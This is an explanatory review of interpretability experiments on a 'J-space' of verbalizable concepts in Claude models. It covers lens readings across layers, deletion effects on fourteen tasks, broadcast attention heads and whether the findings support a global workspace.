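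They then tested the difference in reverse, using probes for four properties. A probe is a direction in the model's activations that separates texts with a property from texts without it, and they first removed the J-space part of each one. Telling the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was written in Python raised "python" in the lens by several standard deviations but left the probe within about one standard deviation of its baseline. For all four properties, text that really had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. A real past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six, but "past" stayed far down the lens ranking.

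The material outside the J-space thus includes information that the model uses and could report if asked. At any given moment, the share of activity already in a form the model can put into words is smaller than the share that a suitable question could bring into that form. Nobody has measured that larger share.

### The band of middle layers

The J-lens gives useful readings only in part of the network. In several measurements, Gurnee and colleagues find that this part runs from about 38% to 92% of the network's depth.

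- Before the band, the scores for different tokens look like random noise. Within it, a few tokens stand out sharply.
- Inside the band, the same word tends to stay at the top of the list across neighbouring token positions, as one would expect of a concept that persists while the model reads. Before and after the band, the top word changes from token to token.
- In the early layers, the J-lens directions crowd into a small subspace. At the start of the band they fan out to span most of the activation space.
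- After the band, the top words match the model's next token much more often, so the J-space there reflects what the model is about to write.

All four measurements use the J-lens, so they don't show whether the early layers lack content that can be put into words or the lens fails to find it. It is plausible that the lens fails, because an averaged table only roughly approximates what the later layers do, and from an early layer there are more of them to approximate. The boundaries are probably also less sharp than they look. The researchers sampled only 25 layers, which they say exaggerates the sharpness, and in some models the transition is more gradual.

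### A test with mixed words

One experiment checks the start of the band without relying on the lens. At the first layer, each token's list of numbers is a fixed pattern called its embedding. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and replaced the country name at the end with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

mixture = (1 − α) × country B + α × country A

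They increased α from 0 to 1 in steps, for 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer they measured where the activation lay on the line between the pure-B activation, scored as 0, and the pure-A activation, scored as 1. If the network passed the mixture along unchanged, an input with 60% of country A would score 0.6 at every layer.

In the early layers, the score followed the mixture roughly in proportion. From about layer 38, it stayed near 0 or near 1 and switched between them at a threshold value of α. For mixtures balanced so that neither country was favored on average, individual prompts scored close to 0.5 in the early layers. By halfway through the network, the J-space component scored near 0 or 1 on most prompts, while the remainder still scored near 0.5 on many. By the middle of the band, both parts scored near 0 or 1.

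The earlier remark that J-space contents become all-or-none is based on this result, which supports the theory's prediction of a sudden commitment to one reading. The main measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so the result is also evidence that something really changes in the model near the start of the band.

The result is weaker evidence that information enters a separate workspace at that point. The switch got steadily sharper between about layers 21 and 42, so the sharpening began well before the band. The whole activation switched, and the J-space component did so only somewhat more sharply and earlier than the rest. A simpler explanation might be enough. Training never included a half-and-half country, and the model's later layers may push any unfamiliar input towards the nearest familiar one. Dehaene and Naccache, who had asked for a test of this kind, suggested that a better one would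 show pictures of varying contrast to a model that can read images.

### Holding several things at once

Several of the 25 directions can relate to a single idea. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 comma-separated words and applied the lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 at any layer in the band. After just one word, "shark", the lens gave "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean", almost none of which appeared in the list.

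When the words in a list were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at any comma, and the number stayed flat as the list grew. Only one or two were present at a single layer, so the model seems to hold different items in different layers. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were present within the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. The researchers think the model represents the category through its members instead of remembering 80 separate items. When the list moved from animals to colours, the animal words disappeared within a few items.

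A demanding task such as arithmetic took up more room than holding a concept in mind. The researchers had the model copy a sentence while concentrating on two things. Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance (0.46, against 0.53 expected). A concept and the answer to an arithmetic problem rarely did (0.09, against 0.29 expected). The answer reached the top of the lens list somewhere in the response in 95% of trials when arithmetic was the only mental task, and in 72% when the model also had a concept to hold.

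The model can probably hold more than six items at once. The task didn't require it to keep earlier words active, and attention can retrieve them later from their own positions. Six is how many it keeps active by default while reading a list. People can usually hold three or four items in working memory, according to Dehaene and Naccache, but they don't have a perfect record of what they just read, so the comparison is loose.

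### What a share of variance can't show

In the spider-and-ant example, a plane with 15% of the activation's squared length held everything the leg-counting block needed, and the share can be even smaller. The 10% figure therefore doesn't imply that about nine tenths of a model's processing is automatic.

Suppose an activation has 4 units along one direction and 1 unit along another at right angles to it. The squared length is 4² + 1² = 17, and the second direction contributes 1/17 of that, or 5.9%. A circuit that reads only the second direction would lose its entire input if that 5.9% were removed, but its result would not change if the other 94% were. A circuit can also multiply its input by large weights, so a weak signal can have a strong effect on its output.

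The large remainder isn't necessarily responsible for most of the model's computation, because a direction may vary a great deal from token to token and still affect very few later computations. *J-Space* similarly warns that the figure measures neither a share of the model's dimensions nor an amount of information.

This gap between size and importance occurs in practice in smaller networks. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that networks trained to compute several features of their input represented some more strongly than others, even though they had learned to compute all of them. Many common methods of analysis favour the signals that carry the most variance, and the paper speculates that the most complex and interesting signals in a brain may be in components with little variance.

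A follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), describes networks that learned both an easy and a hard task but whose activations looked very similar to those of networks that learned only the easy one. Someone who compared only the activations could easily miss that the first kind of network also did the hard task. The paper warns of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers concentrate on features that produce strong signals. It notes that the easy features did play a causal role in what the networks did, but that other important features may be hard to detect unless the researcher already knows what to look for.

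The J-lens partly avoids this problem because it selects directions by their effect on the model's words, even if they carry little variance. This is how it found a small component that matters for reasoning. But it is biased towards content that has a word. If the remaining 90% contains complex reasoning in some other form, neither a variance measurement nor the J-lens would reveal it. Only interventions can show whether that remainder is automatic.

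### What the lens can miss

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it can name only concepts that the vocabulary expresses in a single token. Claude's representation of a prompt injection (instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model) shows up as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Nanda expects similar trouble with numbers, since many models split "22" into two tokens but probably have one direction for the number.

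Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. For the first, the template lens, they had Claude write short passages leading up to each of about 12,700 common words. They then averaged the model's activations at the end of each word's passages and corrected for how activations vary in general. On 126 two-hop prompts, the J-lens found hidden concepts much less often when the word for the concept was longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. But the template lens sometimes skipped to the answer too early, as the tuned lens does, because its directions come from correlations with upcoming words instead of measured effects.

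The second extension, the oracle lens, uses a trained model to propose whole phrases that describe an activation. On Claude Haiku 4.5, these phrases accounted for 31% of the variance on average. That number isn't directly comparable with the 10% for Sonnet 4.5, because the researchers first rescaled the activations so that directions with large variation counted no more than others. Many of the phrases were also just predictions of the upcoming text. The measured share that can be put into words depends on which words the method allows and how it weighs the activation's directions.

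A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate to one another. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might mean that a spider has eight legs, or they might be three unconnected associations. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and also say that they can't make sense of the top words at some positions.

Because of these gaps, Butlin and colleagues don't expect the J-space to match the W-space exactly. W-space is their name for whatever set of representations really works as a shared workspace in the model, if there is one. A vocabulary has separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", as well as tokens for punctuation that have no meaning. The W-space might instead have one representation for a dog, another for a sheepdog, and others for a dog that does something and a dog that something happens to.

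Butlin and colleagues think this mismatch probably leads to an underestimate of the J-space's capacity, because the lens can't count concepts that lack a token. Dehaene and Naccache worry that the 25 directions overstate the number of ideas, because several tokens can express the same idea. Both effects could be present, and nobody knows which is larger. Gurnee and colleagues suggest comparing candidates for the workspace by how closely each can approximate the activations the model produces. Two candidates that fit about equally well everywhere would count as close, even if they had no direction in common.

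## Switching these representations off

Exchanging one concept for another, as in the 90 questions that each had an unstated step, shows only that a particular answer depends on a particular representation. To test how much of the model's ability depends on the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the J-space's strongest contents while Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked through fourteen tasks and ordinary text.

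### What the deletion removes

At each token position and every layer in a chosen band, the researchers found the ten J-lens directions with the largest amounts in the activation, set those amounts to zero, and let the forward pass continue.

In the earlier three-number example, deleting the 5 units of "spider" from the activation (3.8, 3.4, 12) subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0) and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 12). The one unit of "ant" is unchanged because its direction is at right angles to that of "spider".

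Directions for related concepts usually overlap, so deleting one damages the others. Suppose the model stores "spider" along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "crab" along (0.6, 0, 0.8), which gives an overlap of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. An activation with 5 units of "crab" is (3, 0, 4). Deleting "spider" changes it to (1.92, −1.44, 4), and reading out "crab" then gives 4.35 instead of 5. The loss is 13%, the square of the overlap. For two unrelated directions with the typical overlap of 1/64, the loss would be less than 0.03%.

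The researchers first ran the model without deleting anything and noted the ten tokens it ranked most likely to come next at each position. They never deleted those tokens' directions, because doing so might stop the model from giving an answer it had already worked out, which would look like a failure of reasoning. In the spider question, this rule keeps the direction for "8" but allows the one for "spider" to be deleted.

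Results from other models suggest the precaution matters. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested an ordinary model, Qwen, and two looped models, Ouro and Huginn, which run the same layers several times. Deleting the direction for the concept a question was about left the answer unchanged in 72% of cases for Qwen, 71% for Ouro and 61% for Huginn. Deleting the direction for the answer itself left the answer unchanged in 53% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Ouro and 0% for Huginn. Deleting an unrelated word's direction never changed an answer. The samples are small (the 61% is 17 of 28), so the difference between 61% and 72% may be chance.

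The same experiments show why a deletion should cover many layers and several directions. When the researchers deleted one concept during only the second of Ouro's loops, no answer changed, because the later loops rebuilt the concept from what remained. But the later loops could not restore the J-space contents when they deleted ten directions. Gurnee and colleagues always deleted ten directions and varied the width of the band of layers, calling the three widths light, medium and heavy.

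Anthropic's summary overstates the experiment by describing it as deleting the J-space entirely. About 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once, and around 15 weaker ones remain after the deletion, along with any concept that has no token of its own. The model may be using some of these in the tasks it can still do.

The researchers also ran a control that deleted random directions over the medium band. Such a control is fair only if it removes as much of the activation as the real deletion does. Ten arbitrary directions in 4,096 dimensions account for an average of 10/4,096, or about 0.24%, of an activation's squared length. The ten strongest out of 100,000 would account for about 4%, even if all 100,000 were random.

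In a related experiment on how models describe experiences, Gurnee and colleagues matched their controls to the size of the J-space deletion at every layer and position. The deletion made the descriptions much flatter and more mechanical, while the controls left them nearly unchanged. This is good evidence that the effect depends on which directions are deleted, not only on the size of the disturbance, but the experiment covers only one kind of output.

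### The fourteen tasks

The table shows scores on each task relative to the undisturbed Sonnet 4.5. It also shows the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, undisturbed, for reference.

| Task | What the model has to do | Effect of the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose among given answers to exam questions | Almost none |
| SQuAD | Find the answer in a passage and copy it | Almost none |
| Sentiment | Classify the feeling a text expresses | Almost none |
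| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is acceptable English | Almost none |
| Odd-one-out | Find the item that doesn't belong | Almost none |
| Two-hop questions | Give an answer that needs an unstated step | Well below intact Haiku |
| Analogies | Complete an analogy | Well below intact Haiku |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions with no options to choose from | Well below intact Haiku |
| Caesar cipher | Decode text whose letters have all shifted by a fixed amount | Well below intact Haiku |
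| Translation | Write a text in another language | Well below intact Haiku |
| Summarisation | Write a summary | Well below intact Haiku |
| Sonnets | Write a sonnet | Well below intact Haiku |
| GSM8K, answered directly | Solve a school mathematics problem without writing the steps | Much larger than with written steps |
| GSM8K, with written steps | Solve the same problem and write the steps out | Much smaller than without them |

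Performance on the five tasks at the top held up even under the heavy deletion. On the two-hop questions, the undisturbed model scored almost perfectly, but the heavy deletion brought its score close to zero.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the first group as tasks that a model can solve by shallow classification, comparison or factual recall, and the second as tasks that need "recall or free-form generation grounded in inferred content". Recall appears in both explanations, and the results for it are mixed. MMLU and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, but performance held up on MMLU and fell below a smaller model's on TriviaQA. Anthropic's statement that recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space fits the MMLU result better than the TriviaQA result.

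Trivia questions often describe their subject without naming it, which could explain some of the drop. "In which country was the author of *The Trial* born?" is a two-hop question, because the model must identify Kafka before recalling his birthplace. Researchers could check this explanation by comparing how much the deletion lowers accuracy on questions that name their subject and on questions that only describe it. If the drops were equal, recall itself would seem to need the J-space, at least when the questions aren't multiple-choice.

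### Writing the steps down

The GSM8K comparison is especially informative because both versions use the same problems. If a problem has someone buy 4 boxes of 6 pens and give 5 pens away, a model that writes out its steps puts "24" into the text, where later positions can retrieve it through attention. To answer "19" immediately, the model has to hold 24 in its activations while later layers subtract 5. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the result to mean that writing out the steps moves into the text what the model would otherwise have to carry in its J-space.

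Written reasoning probably benefits from the rule that protects likely next tokens, as well as from having intermediate results in the text. Just before the model writes "24", that token is among the most likely to come next, so the researchers leave its direction alone. When the model answers directly, it doesn't write 24, so the rule doesn't protect that direction.

Answering without steps is also harder for an undisturbed model. Answers that the model barely gets right are easier to disrupt, so some of the difference may come from difficulty rather than from where the model keeps its intermediate results. A cleaner comparison would use only problems that the model solves reliably both with and without steps.

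### The effect on ordinary text

The researchers also deleted the J-space contents while the model predicted text similar to its training data, and measured how often its most likely next token stayed the same. At most positions, the deletion changed the prediction much less than it did on the two-hop questions.

The predictions that changed all depended on a conclusion the model had drawn about the passage as a whole, such as the topic of a clinical paper, the historical setting of a quoted speech, or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Without its strongest J-space contents, the model still produced a plausible but generic continuation that ignored the context. The deleted directions often stood for words related to the missing conclusion.

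This fits the idea that most next tokens follow from grammar and nearby words. But agreement on individual tokens is a poor guide to how well the model writes longer pieces. Suppose the deletion gives each token a 1% chance of a serious mistake. A one-token answer would avoid such a mistake 99% of the time, but a 140-token sonnet would avoid one only 0.99¹⁴⁰, or about 24%, of the time. Damage that hardly shows in ordinary text could therefore ruin a poem even if it isn't specific to poetry.

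### Choosing an answer or producing one

The tasks divide better by the form of the answer than by whether they need reasoning or pattern completion. In all five tasks where the score held up, the model chooses from a few possibilities or picks out something already in the prompt. In the seven that fell below Haiku, it has to produce something that the prompt doesn't contain. Reasoning is a weaker dividing line because the MMLU score held up, though some of its questions surely need reasoning, and the score fell on translation, which many people would call a practised skill.

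Noise could create this pattern even if the deletion damaged every task equally. Suppose the model gives each candidate answer a score with some random noise, and the right answer's score is on average higher than the others by five times the size of that noise. The right answer then beats three wrong answers 99.9% of the time and 999 wrong answers about 95% of the time. If the deletion shrinks the advantage to three times the noise, the right answer still beats three wrong answers about 96% of the time, but it beats 999 only about 41% of the time. Judged by accuracy alone, the deletion would seem to have destroyed the model's ability to produce answers but spared its ability to choose between them.

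However, it is hard to explain the size of the effect on two-hop questions this way. To cut success with a thousand candidates to about 2%, the deletion would have to shrink the advantage to about the size of the noise. The success rate with four options would then be about 55%. MMLU scores stayed near normal, so the deletion must have hurt performance more on two-hop questions than on exam questions, unless the advantage on exam questions was far larger to begin with.

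The rule that protects likely next tokens could also reduce the damage on tasks where the model chooses from given answers. When the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question, the letters A to D are probably all among its ten most likely tokens, so the deletion would leave in place the directions it needs for its reply. Writing a rhyming poem requires the model to plan further ahead. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, the model had the rhyme word "fight" in its J-space before it wrote the first word of the line. "Fight" wasn't about to be the next token, so the deletion could have removed it.

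Two results show that open-ended production doesn't always fail. Written solutions to mathematics problems held up better than bare answers, although they are much longer and so give the model more chances to go wrong. Gurnee and colleagues also had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories with ten J-lens directions deleted between 38% and 54% of the network's depth. An automatic grader, Claude Opus 4.6, gave the stories only slightly lower marks for quality.

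The stories may have survived because that band was narrow. The researchers mention that deleting more directions, or deleting in later layers, tended to make the model's open-ended descriptions incoherent. In Haiku 4.5, even the basic deletion made the descriptions incoherent before it changed their character. Whether a model writes fluently without its J-space therefore depends on how much the researchers delete and which model they use.

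### Whether harder tasks simply break first

The two-hop questions are evidence against the idea that the deletion makes the model generally worse, so that it loses the hardest tasks first. The undisturbed model got nearly all of them right, so they are easy by the most obvious measure, but after the deletion it lost almost all of its ability to answer them.

However, a model can score highly on a task using a method that is easy to disrupt. If it answers a two-hop question through a single chain of steps, disrupting one step is enough to lose the answer. On an exam question, it may have several partial clues that point to the same option, so it may still answer correctly after losing one. Accuracy in the undisturbed model doesn't distinguish between these cases, so researchers would need another measure of difficulty, such as how much random noise a task can withstand.

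The comparison with Haiku could help here. Suppose Sonnet with the deletion falls below Haiku on two-hop questions, but still does as well as the original Sonnet on a task where Haiku does clearly worse. It would then be better than Haiku in one respect and worse in another, so no single scale from weak to strong models would place it correctly. MMLU could be such a task, since larger models generally do better on it. The seven large drops alone would only show that Sonnet with the deletion does poorly on those tasks.

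### Single and double dissociation

Psychologists who study brain damage have long faced the same problem when an injury impairs one ability and spares another, which they call a single dissociation. If reasoning requires 80% of a system's capacity and grammar requires 40%, damage that leaves 60% will impair reasoning and spare grammar, even if both use the same parts of the system.

A double dissociation also requires a second kind of damage that impairs grammar and spares reasoning. If the two abilities differed only in how much of one shared resource they need, as in the capacity example, such damage could not exist, because removing enough to break grammar would also break reasoning. Finding it would rule out that explanation.

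The results on the fourteen tasks are a single dissociation. The reverse test would be to damage representations outside the J-space until the model failed at sentiment classification or grammar, then check whether it could still do two-hop reasoning. This may be impossible to do cleanly, because a model has to parse a question before it can reason about it. A more realistic goal is to damage the grammar of the model's writing while leaving its understanding intact.

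*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an example of roughly this kind in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, though the researchers disabled neurons instead of J-space directions. They asked the model how ageing in heat affects a rubber band. With its language neurons disabled, the model correctly answered that the band would pull back more weakly and return less completely to its original length, but it made grammatical mistakes. With its physical-reasoning neurons disabled, it wrote grammatical sentences that got the physics wrong. This has the form of a double dissociation, but the comparison covers one question and relies on reading the answers. It also doesn't show whether the physical-reasoning neurons use the J-space.

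A double dissociation doesn't prove that a system has separate modules. In 1995, the psychologist David Plaut analysed a simulated network that pronounced words by way of their meaning and had no separable components. Damage sometimes impaired concrete words more than abstract ones and sometimes did the reverse. A researcher who saw one case of each might wrongly conclude that the network had a store for each kind of word. Repeating the damage many times, with different neurons or directions, helps show whether a contrast is systematic.

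Gurnee and colleagues found one contrast of this type inside the J-space. They wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They then asked the model to name either the country or a country the sentence was *not* describing. The test used 63 sentences on which the undisturbed model did both reliably.

When the researchers deleted the direction for the implied concept (here "France") in the early part of the band, from 38% to 54% of the network's depth, the model could still name the country. But when told to avoid naming it, the model said "France" about five times as often as it did without the deletion. Weakening another concept of the same category by an equal amount had a significantly smaller effect. When they deleted the direction between 75% and 92% of the depth, the model became less likely to say "France"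 under either instruction, so it got worse at naming the country and better at avoiding it.

The late result is almost inevitable, since those layers carry what the model is about to say. The early result is more interesting because it shows that the model needs a J-space representation to hold back a word that it can say without one. Together, the results also rule out the explanation that one instruction is simply harder than the other, since each kind of deletion harms a different one. But both deletions removed J-space directions, so comparing them can't show what the rest of the network does alone.

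### What it means to call a task automatic

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that if "automatic" meant independent of the J-space, it would only partly match human automaticity. Answering exam questions would count as automatic, although people usually find it hard. Translation would not count, because it depends on the J-space, even though a fluent bilingual person may do it with little effort.

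It is legitimate to define automatic tasks as those that don't need the J-space, but "automatic tasks don't need the J-space" is then true by definition and can't be evidence. If sentiment classification had collapsed and two-hop reasoning had survived, the researchers could have swapped the labels on the two tasks and kept the sentence. The experiments found that the model failed at two-hop questions but could still classify sentiment, and either result could have been different.

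Whether a task counts as automatic or flexible also depends on how the deletion is done. A task that the model can still do after the light deletion but not after the heavy one would be automatic by one test and flexible by the other. A task that relies on concepts the J-lens can't name would look automatic because the deletion would miss them. Numbers may be an example. Gurnee and colleagues had little success redirecting answers by swapping number words, and they couldn't tell whether the model handles small integers outside the workspace or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

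To avoid the circularity, researchers need to sort tasks before they delete anything. They could sort them by what each task requires. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model uses the J-space when it must pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the context calls for. Two of their experiments fit this suggestion, one on the language of a Spanish passage and one on the length of a line of text. In both, exchanging the relevant concept changed the model's answers to questions but not its routine continuation of the text. People who hadn't seen any results could use this rule to split the MMLU questions, for example, into those with a hidden step and those without, and predict that the deletion would hurt performance only on the first group.

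Psychologists commonly treat a task as automatic if people can do it alongside another demanding task with little loss, a criterion that doesn't require anyone to judge how the task works. A researcher could ask a model to carry out a sum silently while it classified sentiment or answered two-hop questions, and record only how much its accuracy dropped. This measurement wouldn't use the J-lens. If the tasks that suffered most from the second task were also the ones that failed under deletion, the link between flexible thinking and the J-space would be an empirical finding, not a result of how flexible thinking was defined.

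Two tasks can interfere with each other for reasons unrelated to a shared workspace, which weakens the test. Asking for a sum makes the prompt longer, and the model may follow longer instructions less well. A control prompt of the same length with an easy second task, such as ending with a full stop, would show how much of the loss came from the sum.

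## How the rest of the network connects to these representations

Deleting the J-space shows which tasks fail without it, but not why such a small component matters so much. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the reason in the network's weights. Later layers can read everything in the residual stream, so if the J-space works like a broadcast, their weights must respond more strongly to it than to the rest of the stream.

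The researchers tested whether the MLP blocks broadcast from layer to layer, and whether the attention heads broadcast from one token position to later ones.

### Reading connections off the weights

Each neuron in an MLP block has an input pattern (a column of the table W₁) and an output pattern (a row of W₂). Comparing a concept's direction with the input pattern shows how strongly the neuron reads that concept, and comparing it with the output pattern shows whether the neuron writes it.

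Suppose a neuron's input pattern is (3, 4, 0) and its output pattern is (0, 0, 2). One unit of "spider", stored as (0.6, 0.8, 0), gives the neuron a value of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, so it adds 5 × (0, 0, 2) = (0, 0, 10) to the stream. One unit of "ant", stored as (0.8, −0.6, 0), gives 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, so the neuron adds nothing. This neuron reads "spider" but not "ant". A neuron whose output pattern was a multiple of (0.6, 0.8, 0) would write "spider" to the stream.

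This test runs no text through the model, so the result doesn't depend on which prompts are chosen. But it shows only what a neuron could respond to. If the rest of the activation keeps a neuron far below its threshold, adding one unit of the "spider" representation will have no effect on the neuron's output, however closely the patterns match.

### How strongly the next layer responds

Gurnee and colleagues measured a whole MLP block at once. They fed it a direction v of length 1 from the layer before, recorded the length of the output, and divided by the typical result for random directions:

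gain(v) = length of MLP(v) / median length of MLP(r), over random directions r

If a block responds to "spider" with an output of length 3 and to a typical random direction with an output of length 0.3, its gain for "spider" is 10.

The median gain for J-lens directions was close to 1 in the early layers, rose to about 10 in the middle layers, and fell again in the last few. For comparison, the gain for the output patterns of neurons in the preceding MLP block stayed near 1 throughout. A block therefore doesn't respond especially strongly to whatever the previous block's neurons output.

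This comparison is a weak test, because a single neuron's output usually represents only part of a concept. The researchers also measured sparse autoencoder features, which are better candidates for whole concepts. They sorted the features by how sharply their J-lens scores peaked and took 2,000 from each of six ranges. The most sharply peaked 1% had the highest gain, while features from the bottom half had gains close to those of random directions. A recognisable meaning is therefore not enough to produce a strong response in the next block.

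The researchers call the gain a first approximation because they feed each direction into the block alone, whereas in a real run the direction arrives with everything else in the activation. The gain also covers only the next block, so it doesn't measure how strongly later blocks respond.

### Ten times or a hundred times

Anthropic's summary gives a much larger figure, reporting that far more components read from and write to J-space patterns than ordinary ones, by a factor of about a hundred in some parts of the network. This figure counts connections, while the gain measures the size of one block's response. The paper also treats the two separately. In its appendix, the researchers analyse connections to individual neurons and report that directions aligned with the J-space connect both more strongly and more broadly than others.

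The two figures can both be correct. Suppose 10 neurons in a block respond to a random direction and 1,000 respond just as strongly to a J-lens direction. If the neurons' output patterns are unrelated, their contributions partly cancel, and the length of the combined output grows with the square root of the number of neurons. The J-lens direction then reaches 100 times as many neurons but produces an output only √1,000 / √10 = 10 times as long.

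A hundredfold difference in the number of connections can also come from a much smaller difference in their strength, because the count depends on the cut-off for what qualifies as a connection. Suppose the overlaps between neurons' input patterns and an ordinary direction follow a bell curve, and we count only those more than 3.3 standard deviations above the average. About 1 neuron in 2,000 qualifies. If overlaps with a J-lens direction are typically twice as large, a gain of only 2, about 1 neuron in 20 passes the same cut-off, which is a hundred times as many.

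The gain of about 10 is therefore a better guide to how strongly the next layer responds to J-space content than the hundredfold figure, which doesn't imply a hundredfold influence. The gain still doesn't show how much of that response affects the model's answer.

### Heads that copy concepts between tokens

An attention head multiplies the activation it reads by a fixed weight matrix and adds the result at the new position. Researchers can therefore test this matrix with the same kinds of directions.

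Gurnee and colleagues scored each head on two properties. Gain is how much more the head lengthened J-lens directions than random ones. Label preservation, as they call it, is how well a concept's direction still matched that concept after passing through the head. To measure it, they passed each direction through the head, ranked all the J-lens directions by their similarity to the output, and averaged 1/rank for the original directions. If "spider", "France" and "soccer" ranked first, second and fourth for their own outputs, the head's score would be (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.58. They compared this score with the same head's score on random directions, so that a head that copies everything would get no credit.

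Each head's overall score was the worse of its two rankings. A head ranked 2nd for gain and 300th for label preservation would score 300 and rank below a head that was 40th on both. The researchers called the best 1% of heads in the middle layers "broadcast heads".

The researchers repeated the search for several other sets of directions, including neuron outputs, three groups of autoencoder features, and the J-lens directions after a random rotation. They selected the best 1% of heads separately for each set, so the selection didn't favour the J-lens. The heads chosen for the J-lens directions still scored clearly higher on both properties than those chosen for any other set. Among the autoencoder features, those closest to the J-space had the highest-scoring heads.

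Most of the J-lens broadcast heads were in the first half of the band of middle layers, where the J-lens directions occupy the fewest dimensions. This location makes sense because a single head can carry only a limited number of dimensions. A head that carries 64, for example, can relay at most 64 independent amounts, so it could not relay thousands of unrelated concepts exactly.

Earlier work on function vectors, which are patterns that represent the task a model should perform, also found that a small number of heads at similar depths carry them. This makes it less likely that the broadcast heads are only a product of the scoring method.

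### What the model loses without these heads

The researchers then set the outputs of the broadcast heads to zero at every token position. As a control, they removed equal numbers of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, in five separate draws.

| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-lens words that stay in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
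| Positions where the most likely next token changes | 5% | 2% |
| Rate at which the model reports an injected concept (0.54 with all heads) | 0.09 | No drop |

On average, removing the broadcast heads caused about 8 of the 25 words to drop out of the list, compared with 3 or 4 when removing random heads. Most of the J-space contents at a position remained, presumably because the model had computed them there or because other heads had brought them.

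Gurnee and colleagues conclude from the small change in next tokens that the broadcast heads act on the J-space rather than directly on the output, but the random-head control weakens this conclusion. Removing the broadcast heads changed the J-space about 2.4 times as much as removing random heads did (0.33 against 0.14), and the next token about 2.5 times as much (5% against 2%). Removing random heads also changed the J-lens words far more than the output, so that gap isn't specific to the broadcast heads.

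The injection experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers tell the model that someone may have placed a thought in its activations and ask it to report what it notices, while adding a concept's J-lens direction, such as the one for "lightning", at every token of the user's message. The concept has to travel from the message to the model's reply, and removing the broadcast heads cut successful reports by more than 80%. Removing random heads didn't reduce them.

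This shows that some ability to report depends on a small group of heads, but it doesn't prove that those heads carry the concept. They might instead help the model recognise what the question asks for, in which case removing them would lower the reporting rate for every concept. The researchers could separate the two explanations by deleting only the injected direction from the heads' output.

Removing these heads also reduced experiential language (descriptions of how things feel) by about a third as much as deleting the J-space contents directly, while removing random heads had almost no effect. Neither test involves multi-step reasoning, so this experiment doesn't show how much silent reasoning depends on the same heads.

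### A set, a stream or a workspace

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long think these results could support any of three claims. The weakest is that the model has a "privileged set" of representations that it can report, control and use flexibly. The second is that these representations form a "privileged stream", meaning that they also belong together, for example because the same mechanisms control what enters the stream and what effect its contents have. The strongest is that the stream is a workspace in the full sense of global workspace theory, connecting separate modules and sending its contents to all of them.

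They find strong support for the privileged set, mainly from experiments in which changing J-space contents changes the model's reports and reasoning. They aren't yet convinced that there is a stream. They suggest that each representation may instead become available by its own route. Some might be useful for arithmetic and others for creative writing, with little influence on one another.

Whether these representations share a stream or use separate routes matters for whether reasoning is concentrated in the network. If they share a stream, damage to the shared mechanisms should impair arithmetic, poetry and everything else that needs a hidden step. If they use separate routes, damage to one would leave the others working, and the J-space would be a list of well-connected concepts with no common mechanism.

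The gain measurements don't show whether the same neurons read different concepts, since "spider" and "France" could both have a gain of 10 either way. Suppose each concept strongly drives 1,000 of a block's 20,000 neurons. Two unrelated groups of that size would share about 50 neurons by chance, so an overlap of several hundred would be evidence that many of the same neurons read both concepts. Counting the neurons that pairs of concepts share would test for a stream more directly than averaging the size of the block's response.

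The broadcast heads are better evidence of a stream, since one small group scores well over the whole set of J-lens directions. Butlin and colleagues still find this inconclusive, because the scores are averages. A head with an average gain of 4 might amplify a third of the concepts tenfold and leave the rest unchanged. The heads might also copy concepts only partly. Butlin and colleagues would be more convinced by heads that cover the J-space, or a better version of it, more fully and copy it more accurately. This would take a group of heads, because a single head can carry so few dimensions.

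The injection result is some evidence that the heads serve more than a small fraction of the concepts. With all heads in place, the researchers tested 100 injected concepts, and if the broadcast heads carried only a few, removing them should have left most reports intact. Per-concept results would show this more clearly than the overall rate.

### Whether the lens guarantees the result

Butlin and colleagues also object to the evidence on connections, because the directions' wide influence could be a consequence of how they were selected. The J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output, so it should find directions with large effects inside the network, even if each direction produces those effects in a different way.

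A small example shows how the selection could raise the gain. Suppose a unit of direction a raises the score of "spider" by 1 through the residual stream alone. A unit of direction b, at right angles to a, raises the score by 3, but only through the next MLP block, which reads b and writes something that raises the score. The J-lens direction for "spider" combines a and b in the proportions (1, 3), so 3² / (1² + 3²) = 90% of its squared length lies along b, the direction that the next block reads.

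The rotated directions test whether heads favour the J-lens directions merely because of how those directions cluster. A random rotation turns all the J-lens directions together, which preserves their lengths and overlaps but changes how they line up with the model's weights. The rotated set scores low, so clustering alone doesn't explain the preference. But rotation also removes the directions' effect on the model's words, so the objection also predicts weak connections for the rotated set, and this control can't answer it.

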